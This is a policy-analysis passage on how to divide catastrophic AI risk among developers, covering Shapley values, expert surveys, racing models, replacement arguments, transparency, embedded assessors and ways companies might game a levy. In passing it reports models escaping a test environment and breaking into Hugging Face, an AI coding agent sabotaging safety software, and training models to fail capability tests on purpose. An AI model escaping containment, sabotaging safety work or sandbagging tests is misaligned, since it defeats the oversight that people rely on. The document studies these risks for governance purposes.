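| Misuse, by modifiable access | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Loss of control, by first arrivals | 70% | 25% | 5% |
| Dependence, by users | 25% | 65% | 10% |
| Overall share, Priya's weights | 30.5% | 16.5% | 53% |
| Overall share, Jonas's weights | 54% | 30.5% | 15.5% |

Priya's calculation for C is 0.5 × 100 + 0.4 × 5 + 0.1 × 10 = 53. She thinks C carries more than half of the risk, and Jonas thinks A does, although they accept the same three rows of data. Moving ten points of weight from loss of control to misuse raises C's share by 9.5 points and lowers A's by 7.

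Better data on the developers would do little to resolve the disagreement between Priya and Jonas. If an audit lowered the estimate of A's share of first arrivals from 70% to 60%, Priya's figure for A's overall share would fall by 4 points and Jonas's by 7. Their figures would still be more than 20 points apart.

### What experts say about the weights

The broadest recent evidence comes from Saeri and colleagues, who surveyed 272 AI experts from 37 countries between September and November 2025. They used the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously, see a summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and can revise their own. Over three rounds, the experts considered 24 kinds of risk. For each one they knew about, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years. The highest level, "catastrophic", included more than a million deaths, losses above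 $100 billion, or comparable damage to things like democracy.

They did this once for a world that carries on as usual and once for a world that makes practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. The table gives the average probability of catastrophic harm for five of the risks, with 95% confidence intervals where Saeri and colleagues list them in their main results.

| Risk | Business as usual | With practical efforts |
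|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% (16.9 to 26.4) | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% (15.1 to 27.5) | 12% |
| Centralisation of power | 18.0% (12.1 to 24.8) | 11% |
| AI pursuing its own goals | about 17% | 9% |
| Competition between developers | 16.6% (12.0 to 21.6) | 7% |

Turning all these figures into weights would be a mistake. "Dangerous capabilities" covers harm from both misuse and uncontrolled AI, so it overlaps with two other rows. Across all 24 risks, 18 had at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. If those 18 were independent, there would be an 85% chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030. Saeri and colleagues warn against combining the figures this way, because the risks are probably correlated and they didn't ask about the combined probability.

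Two rows can still be compared roughly, if weapons and cyberattacks represent misuse and AI pursuing its own goals represents loss of control. Misuse would then make up about 55% of the combined risk, and C's share of the combined risk would be about 57%. That share could range from 50% to 64% across the confidence interval for the weapons and cyberattacks average.

That narrow range isn't evidence that experts agree, because the intervals only show how precisely the survey measured the average. Saeri and colleagues found that experts disagreed most about how much probability to give to catastrophic outcomes. The weapons category also includes states that build autonomous weapons, and those states have little need for C's downloads.

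The experts may be too pessimistic in general, since people who answer surveys about AI risk are often worried about it. If they doubled every probability, the weights would stay the same, because only the ratios matter. Uneven pessimism is more of a problem. People rated only the risks within their own expertise, so the rows come from mostly different groups, and one group may exaggerate more than another.

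The survey's $100 billion threshold also makes it fairly easy for cyberattacks to count as catastrophic. Anterola and colleagues cite an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. If losses count cumulatively, AI would have to raise that cost by only 4% for five years to reach the threshold.

Experts disagree about whether loss of control is possible at all. The *International AI Safety Report* says that some find such scenarios implausible, while others think even human extinction is possible. It traces the dispute to different expectations about what AI will be able to do, how it will tend to behave and where people will deploy it. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) adds that there are no relevant historical data for estimating the risk. If Priya became convinced that loss of control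 was impossible and kept her other two weights in proportion, C's share would rise from 53% to 85%.

Saeri and colleagues also asked the experts how responsible each group was for addressing each risk. For nearly all risks, general-purpose AI developers received a median score of 4 or 5 out of 5, and governments, regulators and standards bodies scored about as high. Companies that supply computing power and data scored lower, which gives some support to measuring developers by the chips they use rather than the chips they own.

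These ratings don't measure each developer's share of the risk within a pathway. They combine who causes a risk with who could reduce it and who ought to, and they treat all general-purpose developers as one group. An expert could give that group 5 out of 5 while thinking that nearly all the risk comes from one company.

### When one pathway feeds another

Pathways can overlap, just as the risks from different developers can. If misuse and loss of control each had an independent 50% chance of causing a catastrophe, the total risk would be 75%, not 100%, and someone would have to decide how to divide the overlap between them.

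Dividing the risk is harder when one pathway makes another more likely. Anthropic gives priority to forms of sabotage that could raise the chance of some other global catastrophe by half or more. Suppose B's own systems create 4 points of risk, and B uses A's coding agent to write its safety software. The chance that the agent sabotages the software raises the risk to 6 points. The catastrophe would happen at B, so assigning risk by where control was lost would give B all 6 points. But the extra 2 points depend on both companies' systems, so the Shapley value splits them equally, giving A 1 point in total and B 5.

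This can be calculated for two companies and one piece of software. For the whole industry, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, conclude that current methods can't handle the number of variables or the ways they affect each other. The paper, which draws on a workshop with 22 experts, also notes that there are few methods for assigning probabilities to catastrophic scenarios or comparing their importance. The weights in the formula are such comparisons, so for now they have to come from judgement.

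### When no developer is enough alone

Suppose Priya decides that 20 of the 50 points she gives to misuse come from attacks that need both A's model, to find flaws, and a model of C's that attackers can modify. Under the measure of modifiable access, C gets all 20 points. If she instead treats the joint attack as a separate pathway and divides it equally between A and C, C's overall share falls from 53% to 43% and A's rises from 30.5% to 40.5%. The formula can account for such attacks, but only if someone has thought of them beforehand.

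Responsibility for dependence on AI is harder to divide, because dependence may become dangerous only when total use is high enough. Suppose A, B and C account for 25%, 65% and 10% of today's AI use, and people lose control only if use reaches some fraction of today's level. The table gives the Shapley values.

| Use needed, as a fraction of today's | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
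| 70% | 17% | 67% | 17% |
| 80% | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| 95% | 33% | 33% | 33% |

At 80%, A and B are both necessary and C can't replace either, so A and B have equal shares even though B has far more users. None of the rows matches the developers' shares of users. Those shares are the right measure only if the harm grows steadily with use.

The table also assumes that if A disappeared, its users would do without AI. If they switched to B's chatbot instead, people would be just as dependent on AI as before.

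## How competition changes what one developer adds

If a company closes and its users move to a rival's chatbot, the closure removes less risk than the company's own systems were causing. It removes more if rivals had been cutting back on tests to keep up and can now take their time. The three-way race to superintelligence left out both effects because it held the rivals' speed and care fixed. Comparing the world with and without a company requires forecasting what its competitors would do, and people who agree about everything that happens inside the company can still disagree about that forecast.

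### Own risk and induced risk

A developer's total effect on the risk has two parts:

total effect = own risk + (rivals' risk with the developer − rivals' risk without it)

The part in brackets is the induced risk. It is positive if the developer's presence makes its rivals more dangerous, and negative if the rivals would take over some of the developer's risk once it left. The total effect equals the marginal contribution, but is written to show the forecast explicitly.

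Suppose the total risk is 10 points, of which 2 come from one developer's own systems and 8 from its rivals'.

| If the developer leaves | Rivals' risk afterwards | What the developer adds |
|---|---|---|
| Rivals change nothing | 8 | 2 |
| Rivals replace 1.5 points | 9.5 | 0.5 |
| Less pressure cuts rivals' risk by 1 point | 7 | 3 |
| Both of these happen | 8.5 | 1.5 |

An auditor who examined the developer would find 2 points of risk in every row. If careless rivals would add more than 2 points if the developer were absent, the developer's presence lowers the total.

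The effect of a developer's exit depends partly on how quickly rivals replace it. Suppose the 2 points are spread evenly over two years and rivals would take six months to fill the gap completely. The exit would still remove six months of risk, or 0.5 points, as in the second row. A company that says someone else would have built its model anyway should therefore also say how much later that would have happened.

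### The replacement argument

Companies often defend staying in the race by predicting that others would take their place. Anthropic argues in its Responsible Scaling Policy that if it paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, "responsible developers would lose their ability to do safety research". It adds that this situation has not yet arisen. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on the current policy, writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that he thinks some companies not far behind the frontier would see one developer's pause "as an opportunity rather than a warning". In 2023, after starting xAI, Elon Musk said he didn't want to be sidelined in the AI race because spectators don't decide "the outcome", according to Fortune (2023).

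The argument assumes that rivals would take over most of the work. This is plausible for computing power and customers. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their chips, so if either closed, the cloud companies would presumably rent the same chips to someone else, and most customers could switch models quickly. Research is harder to replace. If the company would have been the first to find a dangerous method, its rivals will find it later, so the closure delays its discovery.

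The replacement also has to be at least as dangerous as the original. Suppose developers A, B and C do equal amounts of business and pose 2, 3 and 5 points of risk. If A leaves and the other two divide its business equally, each grows by half, and the total rises from 10 points to 12. If B leaves instead, the total rises to 10.5, and if C leaves, it falls to 7.5. Only A and B can truthfully say that leaving would make things worse. Even A's claim holds only if the others take over more than half of its business, because at exactly half the total would stay at 10.

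C can still make the argument, and outsiders may not know which company is C. The companies' reputations are an uncertain guide. Anthropic has traditionally been more cautious in public than OpenAI, but in August 2026 OpenAI paused some of its work while Anthropic said its own safeguards made a pause unnecessary (Axios, *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026).

When developers are equally careful, each can correctly argue that it adds little risk because rivals would replace most of its share if it stopped. If five developers each pose 2 points of risk, and rivals would replace 1.5 of those points if one stopped, each adds only 0.5. These contributions add up to 2.5 points, although the total would fall by 10 if all five stopped. The argument can justify one company's decision to continue, but it is not a reason to reject an agreement under which all of them stop.

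Karnofsky doubts that a pause would persuade others to follow. He describes a wide grey zone in which a company can no longer show that its models are safe but can't yet convince others that they are dangerous, and he expects people to see a pause in that zone as a false alarm. This worry is reasonable, though a pause is itself some evidence of danger, since it costs the company money. Karnofsky accepts that pausing alone to warn others might someday be the best option, and he says he wouldn't want Anthropic to go ahead with high-risk systems if an industry-wide slowdown looked like an alternative.

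The last premise is that by staying, a careful developer does enough good through its safety research and influence on others to offset the risk it adds. Supporting this premise requires evidence about how rivals respond to the developer's presence, including whether it makes them move faster.

### A model of teams racing

*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, is a mathematical model of several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between zero and some maximum, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its speed is its capability minus its safety level, so every precaution slows it down. The fastest team wins, and the chance that its AI avoids disaster equals the team's safety level.

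A team values winning safely at 1 and a disaster at 0. Its "enmity" determines how much it values another team's safe win, from 1 if it doesn't mind losing to 0 if it considers losing as bad as a disaster. Each team drops precautions until the extra chance of winning is no longer worth the extra danger.

The table shows the resulting chance of disaster when capabilities range from 0 to 2 and enmity is at its maximum.

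| What each team knows | 2 teams | 3 teams | 5 teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 33% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 50% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 53% | 67% |

In the first row, every team chooses the same safety level:

safety = maximum capability / (number of teams × enmity)

with a ceiling of 1. Five teams with full enmity choose 2/5, or 40%, which leaves a 60% chance of disaster. If enmity halves, they choose 80% and the risk falls to 20%. How much the companies mind losing to one another can therefore matter as much as how many of them there are.

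A newcomer to this race adds its own risk plus any change it causes in the other teams' risk. When a third team joins two, the total risk rises from 0% to 33%. The newcomer wins a third of the time, so its own systems account for 11 of those 33 points. The other 22 come from the original two teams, which posed no risk before it joined. When a fifth team joins four, the total rises only from 50% to 60%, and the newcomer's own systems account for 12 points. The other four teams become less careful but also win less often, so their combined risk falls from 50 points to 48. The newcomer's own risk therefore greatly understates the 33 points it adds in the first case and slightly overstates the 10 it adds in the second.

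More information about capabilities makes this race more dangerous. When every team can see the others' capabilities, the leader can take only as many precautions as its lead allows without being overtaken. It will be very careful if it is far ahead and reckless if a rival is close, and close races are common enough to raise the average risk. One of Anthropic's commitments similarly ends once the company no longer believes it has a significant lead.

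Adding a team can also lower the risk slightly if teams hardly mind losing and each knows only its own capability, because the best of several teams is likely to have more capability to spare for precautions.

The model has one winner and one decision per team, and full enmity is an extreme assumption, since few people would consider a competitor's safe success as bad as a catastrophe. It also assumes that all safety work slows developers down, although a developer that can't control its models may have trouble selling them. Later work relaxes some of these assumptions. In *To Regulate or Not*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020) studied a race in which unsafe developers risk setbacks and punishment, and found that the result depends heavily on how soon somebody can win. If victory is near, developers who ignore safety win, and society is worse off. If it is far off, under some conditions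 society would be better off with more risk-taking. One more competitor could therefore make its rivals more or less careful, depending on how close they think the finish is.

### What rivals have done in practice

Companies sometimes speed up because of a competitor. After DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on X that his company would "pull up some releases". His post is direct evidence of pressure on release dates, though an earlier launch doesn't prove that OpenAI did less testing.

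OpenAI's slowdown in August 2026 had other causes. In July, some of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into parts of Hugging Face. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company couldn't rule out critical hacking abilities in Astra, which was not involved in the break-in. The company paused internal work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements. Eleven days later, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed that OpenAI had paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, and that its largest planned run was still on hold. It described "great cost and delays to frontier research", and estimated that the company's new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored.

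The episode is a small test of the replacement argument. Karnofsky had predicted in February that no frontier company would pause or slow down significantly on its own because of a safety policy. OpenAI did slow down on its own for two weeks, as its policy required, although that may not count as significant. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quoted an analyst who thought Anthropic's decision not to pause would probably make it the first to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly human abilities in all areas.

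OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, less than four weeks after the first announcement, and said it surpassed Anthropic's most advanced models, according to Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026). The short pause evidently didn't put OpenAI out of contention. A year-long pause might have, but nobody has tried one.

Competition for staff may even have encouraged the pause. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety non-profit Fathom, told Axios that more of OpenAI's researchers would have left without the pause. Several senior safety staff had already left. If researchers prefer to work for careful companies, a careful company gives its rivals a reason to improve, so its own induced risk could be negative.

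Companies also seem to copy one another's safety practices. Anthropic credits its first scaling policy, from September 2023, with encouraging OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt broadly similar frameworks within a few months. It says some companies have also built filters like its own against biological weapons. The timing is consistent with Anthropic's account, but OpenAI and Google might have adopted the frameworks anyway, because Karnofsky had been working with METR that year to develop and promote the same idea. Staged release is a more recent example. Semafor notes that OpenAI initially limited Astra to businesses so that they could fix security flaws, much as Anthropic had restricted Mythos Preview.

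Weaker practices can spread in the same way. Williams and Freund worried that other companies would use Anthropic's 2026 rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. By August, OpenAI was rewriting its framework too, but it said this was because most of the document dated from 2023, when the dangers were still theoretical. The timing is therefore only weak evidence that Anthropic's example influenced OpenAI.

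Developers increasingly say that they would like to slow down together. Axios reported in August that all the frontier companies had signed a letter on "pacing the frontier". In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk both backed him (Gupta 2026, *Elon Musk, Sam Altman back Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's call to slow*). Two days later President Trump rejected the idea, telling reporters that whoever wins with AI wins (Stanciuc 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). If the three executives meant what they said, a slowdown at one company would relieve some pressure on the others, which favours the forecast in which exit removes 3 points. But supporting a slowdown in public is easy, and none of the three promised to go first.

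### How Anthropic speeds up its competitors

Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report discusses the company's own effect on its rivals. As thezvi summarises that section, Anthropic hastens AI development elsewhere in four ways:

- Other developers distil its models.
- Others use Claude to help with their AI development, in breach of its terms of service.
- Its internal research spreads to other companies.
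- Its success shows investors what is possible and profitable, so they put more money into AI.

thezvi adds a fifth, which is that developers push harder when they are behind, and he believes this has had a large effect on OpenAI. *Does Anthropic shorten timelines, by working on automatic AI research?*, a forum discussion, makes a related point. So few companies are seriously pursuing AGI that one more makes it seem more real, and other companies and countries then fear missing out. On this view, the race would probably ease if Anthropic credibly stepped back from it, though much would depend on how it did so.

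Some of these effects would outlast the company. If Anthropic closed tomorrow, nobody could distil its models any further, but copiers and developers who use Claude in their own work could switch to another company's models. Research that has already spread would remain available, and investors would still know that AI can be profitable. Closing the company now would therefore avoid much less induced risk than never founding it would have. A critic who blames Anthropic for accelerating the whole field and a defender who says its closure would change little may both be right, because they are using different baselines.

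Anthropic lists several benefits to weigh against the acceleration, including the restricted release of Mythos Preview, its support for safety laws, its alignment research and the information it publishes. These benefits would have to be large to cancel out the risk it adds. Suppose rivals would pose 8 points of risk without Anthropic, but Anthropic adds 2 points of its own and raises theirs to 9 by making them hurry. The total is then 11, and to bring it back down to 8, the benefits would have to remove 3 of the rivals' 9 points, or a third of their risk. thezvi sees some merit in the list but thinks it falls far short of what people had hoped Anthropic would do.

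Anthropic has also written, in a report quoted by the Council on Foreign Relations, that slowing AI effectively, if it were possible, "would likely be a good thing". It can consistently hold this view and keep developing AI, provided that other developers would take its place if it stopped. But Anthropic's account of how it accelerates other developers makes it harder to maintain that it would be replaced, since a company can't easily be both replaceable and an important cause of its rivals' progress.

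### Who pays for a rival's haste

Suppose developer A poses 2 points of risk whether or not it has a competitor. Developer B would pose 4 points alone, but it cuts its testing to compete with A and poses 8. The total is 10 points, of which 4 are induced by competition. The table shows four ways to attribute those 4 points.

| Rule | A | B | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charge the developer that responds | 2 | 8 | 10 |
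| Charge the developer that provokes | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| Charge both in full | 6 | 8 | 14 |
| Shapley value | 4 | 6 | 10 |

Counting the 4 induced points in full for both companies makes their shares 60% and 80%, which add up to 140%. Each figure is still correct as a marginal contribution. Without A, the total would fall from 10 points to 4, so A adds 6. Without B, it would fall to 2, so B adds 8. The 4 induced points appear in both figures because removing either company would eliminate them. A regulator deciding whether to restrict A should use the 6-point figure. A levy that charged A for 6 points and B for 8 would collect payment for 14 points of risk when there are only 10.

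The argument for attributing the added risk to B is that B chose to cut its testing. A may have done nothing except build a good product, and if A's share included its competitors' reactions, a careless company could reduce its own share by claiming that a rival provoked it. The argument for attributing the risk to A is that A could foresee B's reaction. If none of the risk is attributed to A, it has no reason to consider how an early launch or a boast about its lead will affect the rest of the industry.

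The Shapley value splits the induced points equally, but the number it assigns to A depends on how reckless B is. If B were more reckless and its risk rose to 12 points instead of 8, the Shapley value would assign A 6 points instead of 4, even though A had done nothing differently.

A levy could avoid this by holding A responsible only for the reaction of a reasonably careful rival. If such a rival in B's position would have gone from 4 points to 5, A and B would split only that one point equally. A would pay for 2.5 points and B for 7.5, including all the risk added by its unreasonable haste. A regulator would have to judge how a reasonable competitor behaves in a race, but it can set that standard in advance and apply it to every developer.

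## Which of the needed facts outsiders can observe

A regulator who sets a standard for how developers should behave still has to find out what each developer did, and the developers hold most of the evidence. The table covers seven inputs that a calculation of shares may need. The error sizes in the last four rows are rough judgements, because nobody has checked outsiders' estimates of those inputs against the true values.

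| Input | Who knows it | What is public | How outsiders estimate it | Likely error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | The developer and its suppliers | A few figures for power or spending | From chip sales, power and spending | Up to a factor of 1.6 for a company's total |
| Users and revenue | The developer, and its auditors for revenue | Listed companies' accounts, and user counts that companies choose to announce | From leaks and surveys | About 2% for Anthropic's revenue, very large for Google's AI revenue |
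| Abilities of released models | Anyone with access, in part | Benchmark scores | By running their own tests | Several months of progress |
| Abilities and use of internal models | The developer | Occasional risk reports | From later releases | At least several months of progress |
| Strength of safeguards | The developer, in part | Selected test results | By trying to get past them | A factor of 3 to 10 in what gets through |
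| Security against theft | Nobody fully, since a theft may go unnoticed | Security goals and known thefts | By expert judgement | A factor of 10 or more |
| Use of open weights | Nobody | Downloads and copies on public sites | By counting the copies | Unknown, because people can run copies offline |

Outsiders can test a released model directly, but their tests may be too easy. If two models pass nearly every test, an assessor may treat them as equal even though one is much stronger. METR (2026) tried Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks before the model's release. Mythos 5 solved some that every public model METR had tested had failed, and METR could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities from these tasks. METR judged the model to be roughly on trend, relying partly on a little extra information from Anthropic.

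### What developers publish and what they must report

Developers have become more secretive. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the latest edition of a yearly scorecard, rates 13 companies on a 100-point scale for what they publish about their models. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. IBM scored 95, and xAI and Midjourney scored 14. The companies disclosed least about training data, compute and how people use their models, and calculating a developer's share of risk requires two of those three.

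The most open companies tend to matter least for catastrophic risk. IBM, for example, is on none of the usual lists of frontier developers. The five scored companies that belong to the Frontier Model Forum ranked in the middle, and the index's compilers suspect that big companies want to avoid a very low rank but have little reason to aim for a high one. According to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*, xAI and Midjourney published nothing about their models' risks or how they reduce them. Outsiders therefore could not have determined xAI's safeguards from its publications.

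The scores are also getting old. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* lists Claude 4 and OpenAI's o3 among the models the scores are based on. Seven companies wrote their own reports for the index. The Stanford team had to compile the other six, including those for Anthropic and xAI.

New laws make developers report more, though mostly to officials. The EU Artificial Intelligence Act requires developers to record how much compute they used for training and to give the figure to the European AI Office on request. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice also send that office a report on each model's risks and safeguards. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* is a template showing how a developer might satisfy both the code and California's SB 53. Under the template, a developer repeats the full risk assessment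 of its most capable model on the market at least every six months, with exceptions such as when nothing relevant has changed or a stronger model is due within a month.

Under SB 53, a large frontier developer must publish its safety framework and, with each new frontier model, a summary of its assessment of catastrophic risk. It must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from using its models internally, normally every three months. It must report a critical safety incident to that office within 15 days, and alert the authorities within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life.

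California exempts the incident reports and internal-use summaries from its public records law. From 2027, the state's Office of Emergency Services will publish anonymised, combined information about incidents each year. Outsiders could use it to see whether incidents are becoming more common, but not how many each company had. Californian and EU officials will have more information, but both sets of rules let a developer describe its risk in words without giving a probability.

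### One securities filing, several totals

Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing became public on 26 October 2026 and gave outsiders a good check on their earlier revenue estimates. *Anthropic's S-1*, which the investor site Augment compiled in June, put first-quarter revenue at $4.8 billion. The true figure was $4.7 billion, according to *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong*, an article by the journalist Kai Williams (2026).

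Compute is harder to measure, even with the filing. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent $2.4 billion on serving customers in the first half of 2026 and $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research and development. *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) gives a total compute bill of $8.9 billion for the same six months. If $2.4 billion of that went to serving customers, $6.5 billion was left for research, a third less than Kahn's figure. The two articles presumably count different costs.

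Readers of the filing disagree even more about how much Anthropic has promised to spend in future.

| Account | Future commitments |
|---|---|
| Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* | $441 billion |
| Kahn | $475 billion, or up to $750 billion with leased chips |
| Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* | $542 to $567 billion |
| Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* | About $800 billion |

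The largest figure is 1.8 times the smallest. In September, before the filing and some of the deals, AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026) found a little over $180 billion in Anthropic's own announcements. A levy based on committed compute would therefore need an exact definition as well as an honest filing. It would also need similar filings from Anthropic's competitors and a way to convert dollars into chips when companies pay different prices.

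### Assessors inside the companies

Company accounts contain almost nothing about safeguards or internal models, so outsiders need someone with inside access. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees access similar to that of its own staff. They have company equipment and a workspace, and can use internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can't veto their reports, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), but it can require them to redact some information.

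The redactions can be extensive. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious people and some is commercially sensitive, "like compute or training information". In November, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. It gives METR's main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because the information could help other developers move faster. That is a real danger, since faster competitors could raise the total risk, but the redactions leave readers dependent on METR's judgement.

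Greater access also doesn't settle every question. METR saw a private version of Anthropic's August Risk Report and a lot of other unpublished data. It agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Much of the redacted evidence in the acceleration study had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at METR and Anthropic were unsure how to combine it.

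OpenAI has also opened some of its systems to outside testing. METR has published a test of how OpenAI monitors its internal AI agents, and an investigation of how agents behaved in the Hugging Face break-in. METR has also worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon on pilot risk assessments, so it could compare these companies by the same method, if they let it publish the results. But they also give METR access and tokens for its evaluations and research, which they could presumably withdraw.

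Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check because it has too few staff, isn't independent enough, and has no authority that Anthropic couldn't take away. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, but its unflattering findings about Anthropic suggest that these ties haven't silenced it. The point about authority is harder to answer. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared embedded assessors to the supervisors who work inside banks, but a bank, unlike Anthropic, can't ask its supervisors to leave.

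This would matter more if money depended on the results. When METR (2025) reviewed Anthropic's first sabotage report, it warned that its methods would not withstand a developer trying to game the review.

### Estimates for the whole industry

Calculating one developer's share also requires an estimate of the risk from all developers together. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) describes a plan to assess the risk of losing control of AI at each company and combine the results into public assessments of the whole industry. METR ran a pilot the following spring. According to its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning. Information about these models is among what outsiders most lack. But the pilot covered only misalignment in agents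 that the companies use internally, and neither xAI nor any Chinese developer took part.

There is no established method for the wider task. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* finds that the field lacks a stable scientific consensus and that some new safety practices conflict with older risk management standards. It covers five stages of an organisation's risk management, from planning to mitigation, but adding up the risks from several companies is not one of them. To keep its scope manageable, the paper also leaves out recording and reporting, on which any outside estimate would depend. It proposes no solutions, so it is more useful as evidence that methods are missing than as a guide to developing them.

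### How the errors multiply

Suppose we estimate a developer's risk by multiplying three factors, such as how capable its models are, how many attackers use them and what fraction of attempts gets through. We know each factor only to within a factor of 3, meaning that there is a 90% chance that the true value lies between a third of our estimate and three times our estimate. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, they partly cancel, and we know the product to within a factor of

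3^√3 ≈ 6.7

If all three errors reached their limits in the same direction, the product would be wrong by a factor of 27.

Suppose our central estimate of the developer's share is 20%. The error factor of 6.7 applies to the developer's risk, so we have to recalculate the share rather than multiply it by 6.7, which would give 134%. A share of 20% means that the developer poses 1 unit of risk and its rivals together pose 4. If the developer poses 6.7 units, its share is 6.7/10.7, or 63%. If it poses 1/6.7 of a unit, its share is 3.6%. If we know the rivals' combined risk no better than the developer's, the 90% range for the share widens to 1.7%–79%.

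If we overestimate every developer's number of attackers by the same factor, the shares stay the same. Only errors that differ between developers matter, which is a problem because developers probably differ most in their safeguards and internal models.

The least certain factor also contributes most of the uncertainty in the result. Suppose we know compute to within a factor of 1.4, ability to within a factor of 2 and safeguard failures to within a factor of 10. The product is then uncertain by a factor of 11.3, and a perfect audit of compute would reduce this only to 11.1. If testers could narrow the estimate of safeguard failures to within a factor of 3, the product's uncertainty would drop to a factor of 3.8. With the rivals' risk held fixed, the range around a 20% share would shrink from 2–74% to 6–49%. Almost all of an auditing budget should therefore go to safeguards, even though compute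 is easy to audit.

### How companies could lower their shares

These calculations treat the errors as honest. Once a share costs a company money, the company will look for ways to reduce it.

A company planning to train a model with 1.8 × 10^26 operations could instead train two specialist models with 0.9 × 10^26 each and send each question to the more suitable one. Neither model would reach California's threshold, and the company's largest run would be half as big, although its total compute would be the same. The pair might be less capable than the single model, but a large enough levy could make the split worthwhile.

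Moving compute to a partner, or to a country outside the regulator's reach, lowers even the measured total. If A and B use 50 units each and A moves 20 to a partner that nobody counts, A's share falls from 50% to 37.5% and B's rises to 62.5%. Using partners is a normal way to expand. According to Forlini, Anthropic's new data centres will rely on partners to secure the sites and power and to run the buildings, while Anthropic leases the computing. A carelessly written rule could miss the leased compute.

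Because developers' shares of the risk add up to one, developer B has a good reason to report what developer A is doing, but also a reason to exaggerate it. The main source on Anthropic's compute is already a rival's document, OpenAI's memo to its investors.

A company can also keep a model internal, or describe a limited release as something other than a public one. *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos when required*, a forum post, argues that any use outside Anthropic should have counted as external, including use by the first organisations that received Mythos Preview. That dispute is about disclosure under Anthropic's own policy, but under a levy on public models, the same distinction would affect how much a company had to pay.

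Developers can manipulate benchmarks in a different way. They now like to report tests on which their models do well, but a levy on dangerous abilities would reward them for choosing tests on which the models do badly. They could also train a model to fail the test used to calculate the levy.

The inputs are ranked from easiest to hardest to manipulate. The order is a judgement, and the middle places are the least certain.

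1. Internal models, because the company decides what to reveal and outsiders may not know that a model exists.
2. Safeguards, because a company can tune its filters to an assessor's known tests without stopping new attacks.
3. Security against theft, because written procedures can look excellent while staff ignore them, although hired testers can try to break in.
4. Abilities of released models, because companies can choose the tests they report. Outsiders can run others, and customers want to see high scores.
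5. Use of open weights, because a developer could publish through another firm, but it can't hide a public model or control who counts the copies.
6. Compute, because splitting runs is easy but chips, electricity and suppliers' invoices leave records.
7. Users and revenue, because auditors check a listed company's revenue and investors punish a low figure. User counts are easier to adjust, and Google could move AI revenue between divisions.

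The inputs that outsiders can verify most easily generally reveal the least about danger. Revenue is the hardest to falsify but among the least informative, while a company's best internal model may matter most and leaves the least evidence for outsiders to find.

### Verified figures or published ranges

A regulator could use only verifiable inputs, such as revenue, total compute and whether a company has published a model's weights. Companies could then predict their bills and would have less to dispute in court. But leaving out an input treats all developers as equal in that respect.

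Suppose companies A and B have identical revenue and compute, but A's filters let through a tenth as many misuse attempts as B's, so their true shares of this risk are 9% and 91%. An assessor using only the verified figures for revenue and compute would assign each company 50%. If the assessor included the safeguards but got the ratio between the two failure rates wrong by a factor of 3, A's estimated share would be 3% or 23%, both much closer to the truth than 50%. Including the safeguards would fail to improve the estimate only if the assessor understated that ratio by a factor of ten or more, and so judged B's filters to be at least as good as A's.

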